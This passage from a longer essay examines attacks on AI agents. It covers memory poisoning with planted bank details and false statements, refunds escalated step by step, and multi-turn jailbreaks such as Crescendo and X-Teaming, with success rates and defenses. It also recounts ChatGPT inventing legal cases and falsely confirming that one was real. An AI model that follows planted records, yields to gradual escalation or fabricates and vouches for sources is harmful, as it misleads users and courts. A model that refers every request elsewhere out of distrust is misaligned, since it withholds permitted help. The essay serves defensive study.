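Each model played an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. Some of the documents it read contained planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. The labels marked the user's statements as trusted and information from documents as untrusted. In the enforced version, the software blocked any payment or data transfer that relied on an untrusted record, unless the user confirmed it. The simulated user wrongly approved one planted value in ten.

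| Model | No defense | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The figures are the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. When models could see both a trusted and an untrusted record and used one of them, they chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. Labels failed mainly when there was no genuine record to use instead, which fits the evidence on MINJA.

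When no attacker was present, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the models completed correctly without involving the user to 86%, from between 89% and 100%. For each genuine fact from a document, the assistant needed one exchange with the user before acting on it.

When labels were shown but not enforced, the more careful models completed even fewer requests unaided. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini completed only 70 to 75%. The memory software kept merging the user's answers with older, untrusted records and marking the result as untrusted, so the models asked the same questions again. When the labels were enforced, the software kept trusted and untrusted records separate.

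Motwani's planted texts did not adapt to the defense, and the simulated user always knew the right answer when asked. Real users may be less helpful, and when the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, the attack success rate on Llama rose to 15%, even with enforcement. The labels would also miss Microsoft's prefilled messages unless the software marked them differently from what the user typed. The label must come from the software because, as *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found, a system that infers trust from a record's content can give a confident-sounding forgery a high score.

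Instead of blocking actions, a system can use labels to rank trusted records higher in the search. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this in a memory product that Karunanidhi's own company develops. Leaving out some smaller terms, the product ranks each record by

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust

where w_s and w_t are weights. Trust is 0 for outside material and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An outside record therefore wins only if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 · w_t / w_s.

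With the product's original weights of 0.60 and 0.15, the required advantage was 0.175. Karunanidhi added three false statements for each of 120 questions and worded them like the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, and the original ranking raised it only to 32%. Weights of 0.45 and 0.35 raised the required advantage to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%.

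The stronger setting worked by excluding nearly everything from outside sources. In a test with no attack, where the true answers came from an untrusted source, it cut accuracy from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from outside, so that outside records can't dominate the results or be excluded entirely, but hasn't tested this.

### Review before writing

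Software or a person can also inspect each record before the agent stores it. This works well against recognizable commands. Karunanidhi's screening caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a separate test but let through all 360 false statements. One was that a user had 15 playlists, when she actually had 20. The screening could not have detected this error from the sentence alone.

A reviewer needs something outside the record to compare it with, such as the shop's payment ledger for refunds. If a note records that the assistant refunded $180 last week, the software can look up the order and reject the note if no such payment exists. This check would catch an invented refund, but not a real refund that someone granted by mistake or a false note about something the ledger doesn't cover.

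Reviewing records can improve an assistant's memory even when nobody is attacking it, as Xiong and colleagues found with a medical agent. But their strict reviewer simulated a human by comparing each result with the known correct answer. When a language model reviewed a driving agent's records, the agent succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 41% when no records were added. Review can also discard useful material, although Karunanidhi's screening rejected only 109 of more than 124,000 harmless entries.

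### Expiry and retraction

Expiry limits how long a false record remains usable. In Motwani's experiment, untrusted records expired after 20 sessions. This stops an assistant from using a planted bank account months later, but not the next day. Dong and colleagues note that a MINJA attacker can act shortly before the victim does.

The defense also causes genuine records to expire. With it, three of Motwani's models lacked a necessary detail on 1 to 4% of requests, which never happened without it. Asking the user to confirm a detail reduces this loss, because the software then keeps the detail as the user's own statement.

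Retraction is more precise, since it removes everything that came from a source once the source is found to be bad, but it requires a record of where each memory came from. When Motwani retracted the malicious documents from memories without source labels, 67 to 93% of the planted items that the models had saved remained, because the notes didn't include which document they came from. With labels, none remained. However, the labels covered whole sessions, so retracting a bad document could also delete genuine facts from the same session.

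### Memory as evidence

A system can also present memory to the model as evidence of what happened, not as permission to do it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) includes a simple version, a header instructing the agent to use records of past tasks as evidence and adapt to the task at hand. The shop's assistant would then treat a stored waiver the way it should treat its own earlier promise of $180.

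This approach should stop stored commands and invented approvals if the model follows it. Enforcement by the software, as in Motwani's experiment, is more reliable than a header because the model may copy the examples despite the header. Neither method prevents the assistant from giving wrong information. Karunanidhi's false statements contained no claim of authority, and the model repeated them because they looked like evidence.

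An assistant should still follow some of its memories, such as a customer's request for all replies in Spanish. The software has to store such instructions separately and verify that they came from the customer. Telling the model to distrust its memory in general is a poor substitute. Motwani describes an earlier experiment by Kwon in which doing so prevented wrong decisions only because the model then referred every request to someone else.

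## Arguing step by step from an approved request to a prohibited one

A customer can also get a $180 refund without forging anything. Suppose she starts from the $104 refund for the delivery overcharge. On her next order she asks for $112, because $8 worth of gift wrapping arrived torn, and points out how similar this is to the first refund. Then she asks for $130 for a parcel that came late, and $155 for one that missed a birthday. By the time she asks for $180, the assistant has approved four refunds above the limit, and the new request looks a lot like the last one.

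Every approval in this chain is real, and each request resembles the one before, but the $180 has almost nothing in common with the billing error at the start. This is stepwise extension, which means moving from an approved request to a prohibited one through small steps, each justified by its similarity to the last.

Lawyers call this problem the slippery slope. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave a widely used definition in his 1985 article *Slippery Slopes*. Someone who makes a slippery slope argument concedes that the present case is harmless and different from some later "danger case", but claims that allowing the first makes the second more likely. This claim is a prediction, so it needs an explanation of how one decision would lead to the other. Two articles from 2003 provide such explanations, Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* and Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's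 Nose Is in the Tent*.

### What can move a single decider

Most of the literature on slippery slopes is about groups. Volokh defines a slippery slope as one decision making it more likely that *other people* will make a worse one. He leaves aside the fear of one's own later decisions, although he quotes Schauer's comparison with people who keep no cigarettes in the house while trying to quit smoking.

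Rizzo and Whitman also consider a person who makes decisions alone. Robinson Crusoe, for example, could slide from sensible rest into laziness by comparing each day's choice with the last. The shop's assistant is in a similar position, because the same model answers every message and only its context changes. At least four mechanisms could cause it to slide in a similar way.

One is precedent in the strict sense, where an earlier decision binds the decider. Volokh considers this a weak basis for a slippery slope argument, because a court can nearly always base its first decision on narrower grounds. The assistant could explain that it gave the refund because the shop had taken the money by mistake, a reason that would not apply to a late parcel. The assistant's earlier messages also have no authority under OpenAI's Model Spec.

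A judge who sees no good difference between two cases may feel obliged to treat them alike, even when the earlier decision isn't binding. Volokh's example is American free speech law. The Supreme Court first protected political advocacy unless it created a clear and present danger. In 1948 it extended this protection to entertainment, partly because it found the line between informing and entertaining too hard to draw. It later protected most sexually themed entertainment too. Neither extension followed strictly from the decision before it, and as late as 1942 the Court had assumed that "lewd" speech was unprotected. A warning in the first opinion against extending it might not have prevented this, since later judges could find the distinction unconvincing.

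According to Volokh, people may also reasonably ignore a change too minor to be worth their time, or let it pass because objecting would seem petty. Refusing $112 right after approving $104 seems petty, and the customer can keep every step about that size.

Finally, earlier decisions can change what the decider believes. *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, an installment of the same article on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, describes judges who are reluctant to rely on their own moral or practical judgment. They may defer to the policy behind past decisions that don't strictly bind them and come to assume that the policy is right. A language model could do something similar even without being reluctant to rely on its own judgment, because four generous refunds in its context are evidence that it is the assistant of a generous shop.

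### Mechanisms that need voters or a legislature

Other mechanisms have no equivalent in a conversation with one assistant. Volokh discusses the claim that gun registration would lead to confiscation. If registration is a nuisance, fewer people may buy guns, which leaves fewer voters with a personal reason to oppose confiscation. A victory on registration could also give gun control supporters political momentum. Both effects work through elections and legislatures.

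Some slippery slopes occur only when two institutions disagree. A legislature might legalize the sale of marijuana but keep a ban on advertising it. The courts could then strike down the ban, because US law protects advertisements for legal products much more strongly than advertisements for illegal ones. The legislature would have voted only to legalize sales, but it would end up with legal advertising too, which it never wanted.

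Majority voting can produce a slippery slope even if nobody changes their mind. Volokh imagines nine judges deciding whether the constitution protects insults. Four want as little protection as possible. The other five prefer full protection to none, so a proposal to remove all protection would fail five to four. But some of the five would most like an exception for bigoted insults, and they join the four to create one. The rest of the five think singling out one kind of insult is the worst policy. Once the exception exists, they join the four to remove protection from all insults, which the court would have rejected at the start.

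A single decider with fixed and consistent preferences can't be led step by step to an outcome she would have rejected at the start. If she prefers the exception to full protection, and no protection to the exception, then she also prefers no protection to full protection and would have chosen it immediately. A lone decider can be led there only if her preferences change along the way or if she compares each request only with the one before it.

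### A boundary that moves

Rizzo and Whitman illustrate the second possibility with numbers. They place cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action, and count two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. Someone who acts at 0.95 then acts at 0.9, 0.85 and so on down to 0.1, where the action is plainly wrong. She mistakenly assumes that if x resembles y and y resembles z, then x resembles z. This mistake is easy to make because comparing every new case with the whole chain takes effort.

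A variation on their example, with invented numbers, shows how much the outcome depends on which decisions count as precedents. Requests lie on a scale from 0, a request the shop has approved, to 1, a request it has refused. The assistant treats each new request like the nearest decided case and approves ties, so the boundary between approval and refusal starts at 0.5.

A customer asks for something at exactly 0.5 and gets it. If this approval becomes a precedent, the nearest approved case is now at 0.5, and the boundary moves to (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. She asks for something at 0.75, and the boundary moves to 0.875. After n approvals of this kind,

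boundary = 1 − (1/2)^(n+1)

which gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. A request at 0.95 fails at the start but succeeds after four approvals.

| Approvals so far | Every approval counts | Every approval counts, and the shop has refused a case at 0.6 | Only the original cases count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.563 | 0.5 |
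| 4 | 0.969 | 0.581 | 0.5 |

If only the two original cases count, the boundary stays at 0.5 however many requests the assistant approves. A fixed rule to refuse everything above 0.5 gives the same result until the shop itself adds a case. If the shop officially approved a request at 0.4, the boundary between the nearest cases would move to 0.7, but the fixed rule would stay at 0.5.

A refused case at 0.6 keeps the boundary from passing 0.6. The boundary still rises with each approval, and after two approvals it is higher than it would be if only the original cases counted. The refused case also lowers the starting boundary from 0.5 to 0.3, so the system refuses honest customers whose requests fall in between, even before anyone exploits it.

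The order of the requests also matters if refusals count as precedents too. Suppose two customers ask for things at 0.5 and 0.6. If the request at 0.5 comes first, the assistant approves it, the boundary rises to 0.75, and the request at 0.6 succeeds as well. If the request at 0.6 comes first, the assistant refuses it, the boundary falls to 0.3, and both fail. Someone who plans a series of requests will therefore start with the easy one. An assistant that sees a few borderline bad requests early on could also become stricter and stricter with everybody. Rizzo and Whitman make the same point about courts, where following only the decisions that apply a rule would eventually produce too few exceptions.

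The model overstates how much a refused case helps, because real requests don't lie on a line. They differ in amount, cause, product and customer, and the person asking can choose which similarity to stress at each step. Rizzo and Whitman describe such chains, in which a resembles b according to one theory, b resembles c according to another, and the theories contradict each other. A refusal that would block the argument if requests lay on a line may therefore leave another route open. If the assistant has refused $150 for a late parcel, the customer can make the next request about a damaged one.

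### When a firm line holds

The obvious reply is that the assistant can stop partway. It can approve the $104, approve the $112 if that seems fair, and refuse the $180. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because slippery slope arguments seem to treat later deciders as automata who can't help doing the wrong thing. Their main answer is that the later decider is usually somebody else, which helps little when one assistant makes every decision. Another of their answers does apply here, which is that accepting one argument makes a similar one harder to reject, because people who want to be consistent find it uncomfortable to refuse. *Living on a Slippery Slope* likewise grants that drawing a line may answer the logical form of the argument, but notes that people may slide anyway.

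A line is more credible if it is easy to apply. A limit of $100 is harder to dispute than a limit of "a reasonable amount," which people can challenge with a new comparison every time. A reason for the line also helps. Rizzo and Whitman cite the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished reasonable stopping points from effective ones. A ban on experiments after the fourteenth day of development is clear enough to be effective, but there is hardly any moral difference between day fourteen and day fifteen. Someone will eventually ask why the limit can't be a day later, and a customer could ask the same about $101.

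An arbitrary line can still hold if the people arguing about it can't move it. A person's judgment doesn't change suddenly at 18, and the voting age would probably drift if officials decided in individual hearings who was mature enough to vote. The US Constitution protects the age of 18 from this drift because it is so hard to amend. The shop can protect its limit in a similar way by having the payment system enforce it, since customers can argue only with the assistant.

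Exceptions do less damage if they set no precedent. Before the seventeenth century, England's courts of chancery gave relief to the person in front of them, so an exception for one person didn't entitle the next person to one. This approach corresponds to the "only the original cases count" column of the table.

The shop might do better to rewrite the rule so that the $104 needs no exception. It could apply the limit only to refunds for disappointing goods or service, and treat returning money charged by mistake as a separate matter. The $104 would then fall within the rules and would not support a $130 refund for a late parcel. Some doubtful cases would remain, such as the torn gift wrapping, which is arguably a service the customer paid for and never received.

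### Attacks that escalate over several messages

Two well-known jailbreaks resemble stepwise extension. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, gradually leads a conversation from harmless content to prohibited content. Foot-in-the-door, which Weng and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference the same year, is named after the finding that people who have agreed to a small favor are more likely to agree to a larger one. In both, each message seems like a plausible continuation of the conversation. The model writes the earlier replies itself, so the precedents are authentic, unlike those in many-shot jailbreaking.

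Chen and colleagues tested Crescendo on the HarmBench requests with no defense in place. It succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly five times the rates for many-shot jailbreaking on the same models. OpenAI and Google have since superseded both models.

Attack success rates depend heavily on how researchers run and score the attack. Chen and colleagues report 77.0% for Crescendo on Llama 3.1 8B and 48.8% on Qwen 2.5 7B. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which used a different judge, reports 22.6% for the Llama model and 64.2% for the Qwen model, reversing their order. It also reports 10.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

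The newest results are for related attacks. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and adjust the attack together, and another adaptive attack called ActorBreaker. Each attack had five messages to obtain a harmful answer to each of 159 HarmBench requests. X-Teaming succeeded 13.8% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, while ActorBreaker succeeded 8.2% and 26.4% of the time. On the older Llama 3.3 70B, X-Teaming succeeded 80.5% of the time. At least one recent model resists these attacks much better than older ones did, but not every recent model does. When the failed attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna got five more messages, X-Teaming's total success rate rose to between 22.0% and 33.9%, depending on how much of the failed conversation the attacker kept.

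### Likeness, length or disguise

A gradual attack could work because the model treats each request like the similar one it has just granted. It could also work because the conversation has grown long, which can weaken refusals on its own, or because the attacker has hidden the harmful purpose and the model never detects it.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of escalation from that of conversation length by comparing Foot-in-the-door with asking directly and with repeating the harmful request in slightly different words. According to the survey, the repetition produced conversations of comparable length.

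| Model | Asked directly | Repeated | Foot-in-the-door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Length clearly can't explain the whole difference, but the two versions differ in more than the order of the requests. The attacker repeats the request only after a refusal, so the repeated version fills the context with refusals, while the gradual version fills it with cooperative answers. The refusals might act as precedents for refusing, and the answers as precedents for complying.

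In the survey's other experiment, which has a better control, the attacker asks a series of preliminary questions before the harmful one. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when these questions became steadily more harmful, 46% when they stayed mild, and 48% when their harmfulness varied with no steady rise. This is roughly what the numerical model would predict. Approving something at 0.1 moves the boundary only to 0.55, and approving it again moves it no further, so mild questions should achieve less than increasingly harmful ones.

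Other models in the same experiment don't fit so well. Li and colleagues' figures show the steady increase tied for strongest on three of the seven models, though they write that it was strongest on all seven. Mild questions worked as well as rising ones on two Vicuna models, and the irregular order did on Mistral. For those models, a cooperative conversation of any kind may have been enough. The irregular order may also do badly on some models for a reason unrelated to likeness, because a very harmful question near the start provokes a refusal.

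He and colleagues found signs of this. Successful attacks usually began with safe messages and became more harmful later, while many failed ones were too aggressive too soon. Attacks could recover from an early refusal on Qwen 2.5 7B but rarely did on gpt-oss-20b, where the refusal may have worked like the refused case at 0.6. Alternatively, the requests that provoked early refusals may have been harder to begin with.

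They also tested how much each earlier exchange contributed by deleting one at a time and having the model answer the final message again. In successful attacks, deleting a single exchange made the attack fail 47.1% of the time. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same message differently on a second try.

Wei and colleagues removed more of the conversation. They deleted messages from the beginning of successful attacks and ran the rest in a new conversation with fresh replies from the model. On average, about half of the attacker's messages were enough to get equally far. For successful two-message attacks, their reported averages imply that the last message worked alone in about 54% of cases for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail, a similar attack. Chance may have exaggerated these results a little, since each shortened version was another opportunity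 for the model to comply.

When the final message also works when sent on its own, the model is complying without an earlier approval to follow or a long conversation. The earlier exchanges must have helped the attacker find that message by showing her which wordings the model refused and which it accepted, rather than by persuading the model step by step.

Extra history can even make an attack less likely to succeed. When Wei and colleagues continued failed X-Teaming attacks from the most promising point in each, success rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points if they kept all the earlier messages, and by 17.4 points if they kept only the necessary ones. This is hard to explain if accumulated text is what weakens the model.

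Some attacks that Li and colleagues describe rely entirely on disguise. The attacker divides a prohibited task into individually harmless questions and combines the answers herself. The model may be right to answer each question. It makes no bad comparison, and there may be no final request that it should refuse.

No single explanation covers all of these attacks. Similarity to earlier approved requests probably contributes where steadily escalating questions work better than both mild and irregular ones, as on Llama 3, but none of the studies tests this directly. A direct test would keep the user's messages and their order the same but replace the model's agreeable replies with neutral ones of equal length. If the final request then failed more often, the earlier approvals themselves would be contributing to the attack's success.

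### Judging the last request or the whole conversation

The simplest defense against stepwise extension is to judge the final request as if nothing had come before it. This removes the earlier approvals and leaves only the original rules. In the shop, a request for $180 fails because the limit is $100, whether or not the assistant approved $155. Some requests need rewriting before they make sense alone, since people write things like "now do the same for the other one". If a language model does the rewriting, it has to include what the request refers to but leave out the customer's arguments for granting it.

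The method fails when the final request looks harmless. Suppose the customer asks for $60, then another $60, then another, all on the same order. Each request is below $100, and only the total breaks the rule. The method also fails when someone divides a prohibited task into innocent questions. A disguised message that works by itself can get past the judge too, because a judge who sees only that message sees the same thing that fooled the assistant.

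Judging the whole conversation can catch the three refunds of $60. It works best when the judge compares the total the customer has received with the original rule. Judging only whether the latest step is reasonable, given the steps before it, will repeat the assistant's mistake. These checks complement each other, and a system can run both and also check the reply before the user sees it.

Li and colleagues add that checking a single conversation may not be enough. If the customer asks for each $60 refund in a separate chat, the defense has to link the chats. The shop can do this easily because its payment ledger adds them up. Pieces of information are much harder to add up than money, and an attacker can spread her questions over several accounts. The survey analyzes these split attacks but reports no experiments on them.

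A defense can act before the conversation ends. Li and colleagues suggest a monitor that updates its risk estimate with every message and triggers a closer review once the estimate passes a threshold. They want researchers to measure how early such monitors react as well as how often they are right. One existing defense, TurnGate, decides after each message whether to let the conversation continue. Wei and colleagues found that it performed almost as well when training rewarded each decision only for its immediate result as when the reward also took the rest of the conversation into account. This finding is about how to train the defense, since both versions still read the earlier messages.

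Developers can also train the assistant itself. In Chen and colleagues' tests, MUSE safety training reduced Crescendo's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 77.0% to 31.0%, though SafeEnd's single refusal did better.

Early intervention is hard to do fairly because successful attacks, like ordinary conversations, tend to begin with safe messages. A nursing student might ask how a painkiller works, then about safe doses, and then what an overdose looks like. Refusing the first question because of where it might lead would be acting on a slippery slope argument, and would deny help to everyone who meant to stop at the second or third. Rizzo and Whitman treat this as a trade-off between the value of the early steps and the risk of the last one. An assistant that can reliably refuse the last request on its merits has much less reason to refuse the first.

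## Forged authorities in church law and invented citations in court

Stepwise extension starts from a real decision, but lawyers also have long experience with invented ones. For centuries, church lawyers relied on papal letters forged in northern France in the ninth century. Since 2023, judges in dozens of countries have received filings that cite cases a chatbot invented.

### The False Decretals

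A decretal is a letter in which a pope decides a question of church law. Church judges treated decretals much as other courts treat precedents. The False Decretals are a collection that mixes many genuine texts with more than 90 forged papal letters. Historians call the unknown author or authors Pseudo-Isidore, and most now place the work in the church province of Reims in the decades before 850.

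The forgers mainly wanted to protect bishops. Under the emperor Louis the Pious, who died in 840, several bishops had lost their posts after sensational trials. The forged letters gave an accused bishop so many procedural protections that hardly anyone could convict him. For example, his opponents had to restore his office and property before a trial could begin, and he could appeal to the pope. The forgers extended the pope's powers, which also benefited later popes, partly because a judge in Rome was less of a threat to a Frankish bishop than a nearby archbishop or king.

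Some of the forged letters seem to have helped Ebbo, a deposed archbishop of Reims. He became bishop of Hildesheim after 845, although church law generally forbade bishops to move between dioceses. Several of the letters contain material justifying such a move.

The forgers attributed many of their rules to very early popes. These popes had great authority, and readers had little to compare the forged letters with, since the oldest surviving genuine decretals date only from the late fourth century.

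Pseudo-Isidore also produced a companion collection of laws supposedly issued by Charlemagne and Louis the Pious. Most of its text was copied from the Bible, the church fathers and real legal sources, but the Frankish kings had issued almost none of it as law. The forgers mixed in a smaller number of laws they had written themselves to help the bishops.

They also gave readers a story about where the texts came from. The compiler of the letters called himself Isidorus Mercator, which recalls Isidore of Seville, a famous bishop and scholar. The compiler of the laws, "Benedict the Deacon", wrote that he had found them neglected in the cathedral archive at Mainz. He said he had collected them on the instructions of Archbishop Otgar, who was dead by then and could not be asked about it.

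About 100 manuscripts of the False Decretals survive, but the forgeries reached even more readers through other books. Burchard of Worms copied passages into his collection of church law in the early eleventh century, as did Anselm of Lucca later that century and Gratian around 1140. Gratian's collection became the standard textbook in the law schools, where a student would find a rule under the name of an early pope, with no sign that it came from Pseudo-Isidore. The rule also appeared in several other respected collections, which looked like independent confirmation, though all went back to the same forger.

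### Anachronisms and borrowed passages

The False Decretals included an older forgery, the Donation of Constantine, which probably dates from the eighth century. In this decree, the fourth-century emperor Constantine supposedly gave Pope Sylvester authority over Rome and the western provinces. Pope Leo IX quoted it at length in 1054, believing it genuine. A few people had already doubted it, but the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla made the first solid case against it in 1439 and 1440.

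Valla showed that the decree's Latin was not the Latin of Constantine's time. Critics also noticed the word "fief", which belongs to a much later system of landholding, and a mistake in the date. The decree names Constantine and Gallicanus as consuls together, but Constantine held that consulship in 315 and Gallicanus held his in 317. A reader can make all of these arguments from a copy, without seeing the original or searching an archive.

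The same approach worked on the False Decretals. In the sixteenth century, the Protestant scholar Matthias Flacius and his colleagues correctly attacked them as forgeries in a history of the church known as the *Magdeburg Centuries*. But their arguments were often crude, and the Jesuit Francisco Torres wrote a defense of the Decretals. The Calvinist preacher David Blondel provided the final proof of forgery in 1628, when he showed that letters attributed to popes of the first centuries contained extensive quotations from authors who lived long after those popes.

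Many passages in letters attributed to different popes also appeared in the work of later writers. One shared passage wouldn't have proved much, because the later writer might have copied the pope. But if the letters were genuine, a whole series of later writers must have copied from them without ever mentioning them. It is much easier to believe that one forger copied from all of those writers.

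Historians still use borrowed passages to date the forgery. Klaus Zechiel-Eckes thought the first letters came from the monastery of Corbie, near Amiens, in the later 830s. But Eric Knibbs has pointed out that the letters reuse many items from a Corbie manuscript made around mid-century, which seems to rule out a date much before the 840s.

The papacy did try to stop forgers, but its precautions were aimed at a different kind of forgery. Gregory VII once left the usual lead seal off a letter because he feared that enemies would get hold of the seal and misuse it. Innocent III, who became pope in 1198, issued instructions for recognizing false papal letters. He warned that forgers might move a genuine seal to a false letter, or erase the text of a genuine letter and write new text above the seal.

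These checks were useful for a letter that had just arrived, but they couldn't expose the False Decretals, which readers knew only as text in books. Genuine old letters had reached readers the same way, so a missing seal wasn't evidence of forgery. There was no systematic method for testing old documents until the French monk Jean Mabillon published *De Re Diplomatica* in 1681. Scholars who followed him examined a document's dating, signatures, witnesses, seals, writing material and handwriting as well as its wording.

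### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed cases to support his argument that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the deadline. In his June 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, federal judge P. Kevin Castel described how Schwartz got them.

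Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue the point, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting cases, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Because Schwartz could not practice in that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca checked the style but did not look up any of the cases.

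They filed it on March 1, 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The court also searched for the missing cases and could not find them. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. He and Schwartz handed in copies or excerpts of eight. ChatGPT had written six of these, which the two lawyers did not admit until May 25.

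Like the case against the Donation, Castel's analysis of the fakes relied partly on internal contradictions. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight. Another opinion mentions a United Airlines bankruptcy in 1992, about ten years too early, and a third cites itself as a precedent.

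Castel could also check citations against numbered court records, a form of evidence that Valla and Blondel lacked. Every American court case has a docket number, and a published decision has a fixed place in a numbered volume. The docket number and the page given for *Varghese* both belonged to other cases. *Varghese* was supposedly decided by a federal appeals court, but that court's clerk confirmed that the decision was not genuine.

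Finding a different case on the cited page is better evidence of fabrication than a failed search, because a search can also fail when the database is incomplete. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself and not found it, but he told the judge he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access.

At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered that the case existed and was available in the main legal databases. He had also confirmed through his firm's research service that two of ChatGPT's cases were real, which may have misled him about the rest. The fake *Varghese* opinion quotes a real Supreme Court decision, but the quoted words do not appear in it. A reader who checked only that the Supreme Court case existed would have missed the false quotation.

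Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion as its author. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, because LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry and both men had stood by the cases after clear warnings. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He suggested that the outcome would have been quite different if they had told the truth in March or April.

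He also compared their conduct with forgery. Knowingly forging a federal judge's signature is a crime, and one person who used counterfeit court orders received 15 months in prison. That law did not apply because the fake opinions had no signature or seal.

Even after the fake cases had been exposed, the lawyers who represented Schwartz and his firm in the sanctions proceedings accidentally listed three of them in their own brief's table of authorities. They noticed and corrected the mistake.

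### An order based on invented cases

The judge in *Mata* caught the invented cases before he ruled on the motion, but a Georgia trial court relied on fake ones in a divorce case. Nimat Shahid asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before he gave notice by publication. The court refused, citing two cases that do not exist.

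In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order. The lawyer had already cited the same two cases in her own filing. American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, so a citation can pass from a lawyer's argument into a judge's decision without anyone looking it up.

On appeal, Shahid pointed out the fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer ignored this and filed a brief with 15 case citations, 11 of which were invented or irrelevant. The lawyer used one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees.

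The appeals court canceled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose. It made no finding about who or what had put the fictitious cases into the order, and it could only speculate that AI had written the brief. In a footnote, it compared the 73% rate of bad citations with the error rate in a study where general-purpose models were wrong about a court's main ruling at least 75% of the time. This is weak evidence that AI wrote the brief, because getting a question about a real case wrong is different from inventing a case, and the similar percentages may be a coincidence.

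The order also had an advantage over a lawyer's brief, because appeals courts normally presume that a trial court followed the law. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, but she overcame the presumption because anyone reading the order could see that it cited two cases that don't exist. Overcoming it might have been much harder if the order had misdescribed real cases.

A real court had issued the Georgia order, so checking the order's authenticity would not have revealed the problem. A reader had to check the cases it relied on. Readers of Gratian had faced the same difficulty.

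### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), Dame Victoria Sharp gave an English court's judgment on two cases in which lawyers had used AI, or were suspected of using it, and had not checked the results.

In the first, a barrister and solicitor acting for Frederick Ayinde against a London council cited five fake cases. One was presented as a Court of Appeal decision, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Ayinde, R (On the Application Of) v The London Borough of Haringey*. The council asked the court to make the lawyers pay the costs their conduct had wasted. The judge who heard this application found their behavior improper, unreasonable and negligent, according to Hausfeld's *Fake it ‘til you… get referred to the SRA*.

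The barrister denied using AI to prepare the document. Sharp rejected her account and reasoned that she had either included the fake cases deliberately, which would be a clear contempt of court, or had used AI, in which case her denial was untrue. The court could therefore conclude that she had behaved badly without knowing how the fake cases had originated.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun sought damages from Qatar National Bank. The law firm Linklaters notes that 18 of the 45 cases his side cited did not exist. According to DAC Beachcroft, the defendants discovered that others were real but did not contain the passages quoted from them.

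Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* explains that Al-Haroun used public AI tools for his research and that his solicitor relied on that research without checking it. Judges give some credit to a citation because a trained lawyer has vouched for it, but this solicitor had taken the citations on trust from his client, so his name on the document gave the court no extra assurance. The court did not think his conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings, but it referred him to his regulator. According to Local Government Lawyer, it also called on the profession's leaders and regulators to take practical measures against such misuse of AI.

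Invented citations continued after the warning. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently after reading an AI answer during an internet search. According to the report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. When search engines put AI answers above their results, a lawyer can rely on an invented case without choosing to use a chatbot.

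### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about material that AI made up, usually fake citations. It contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a decision normally has to find or imply that someone relied on such material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

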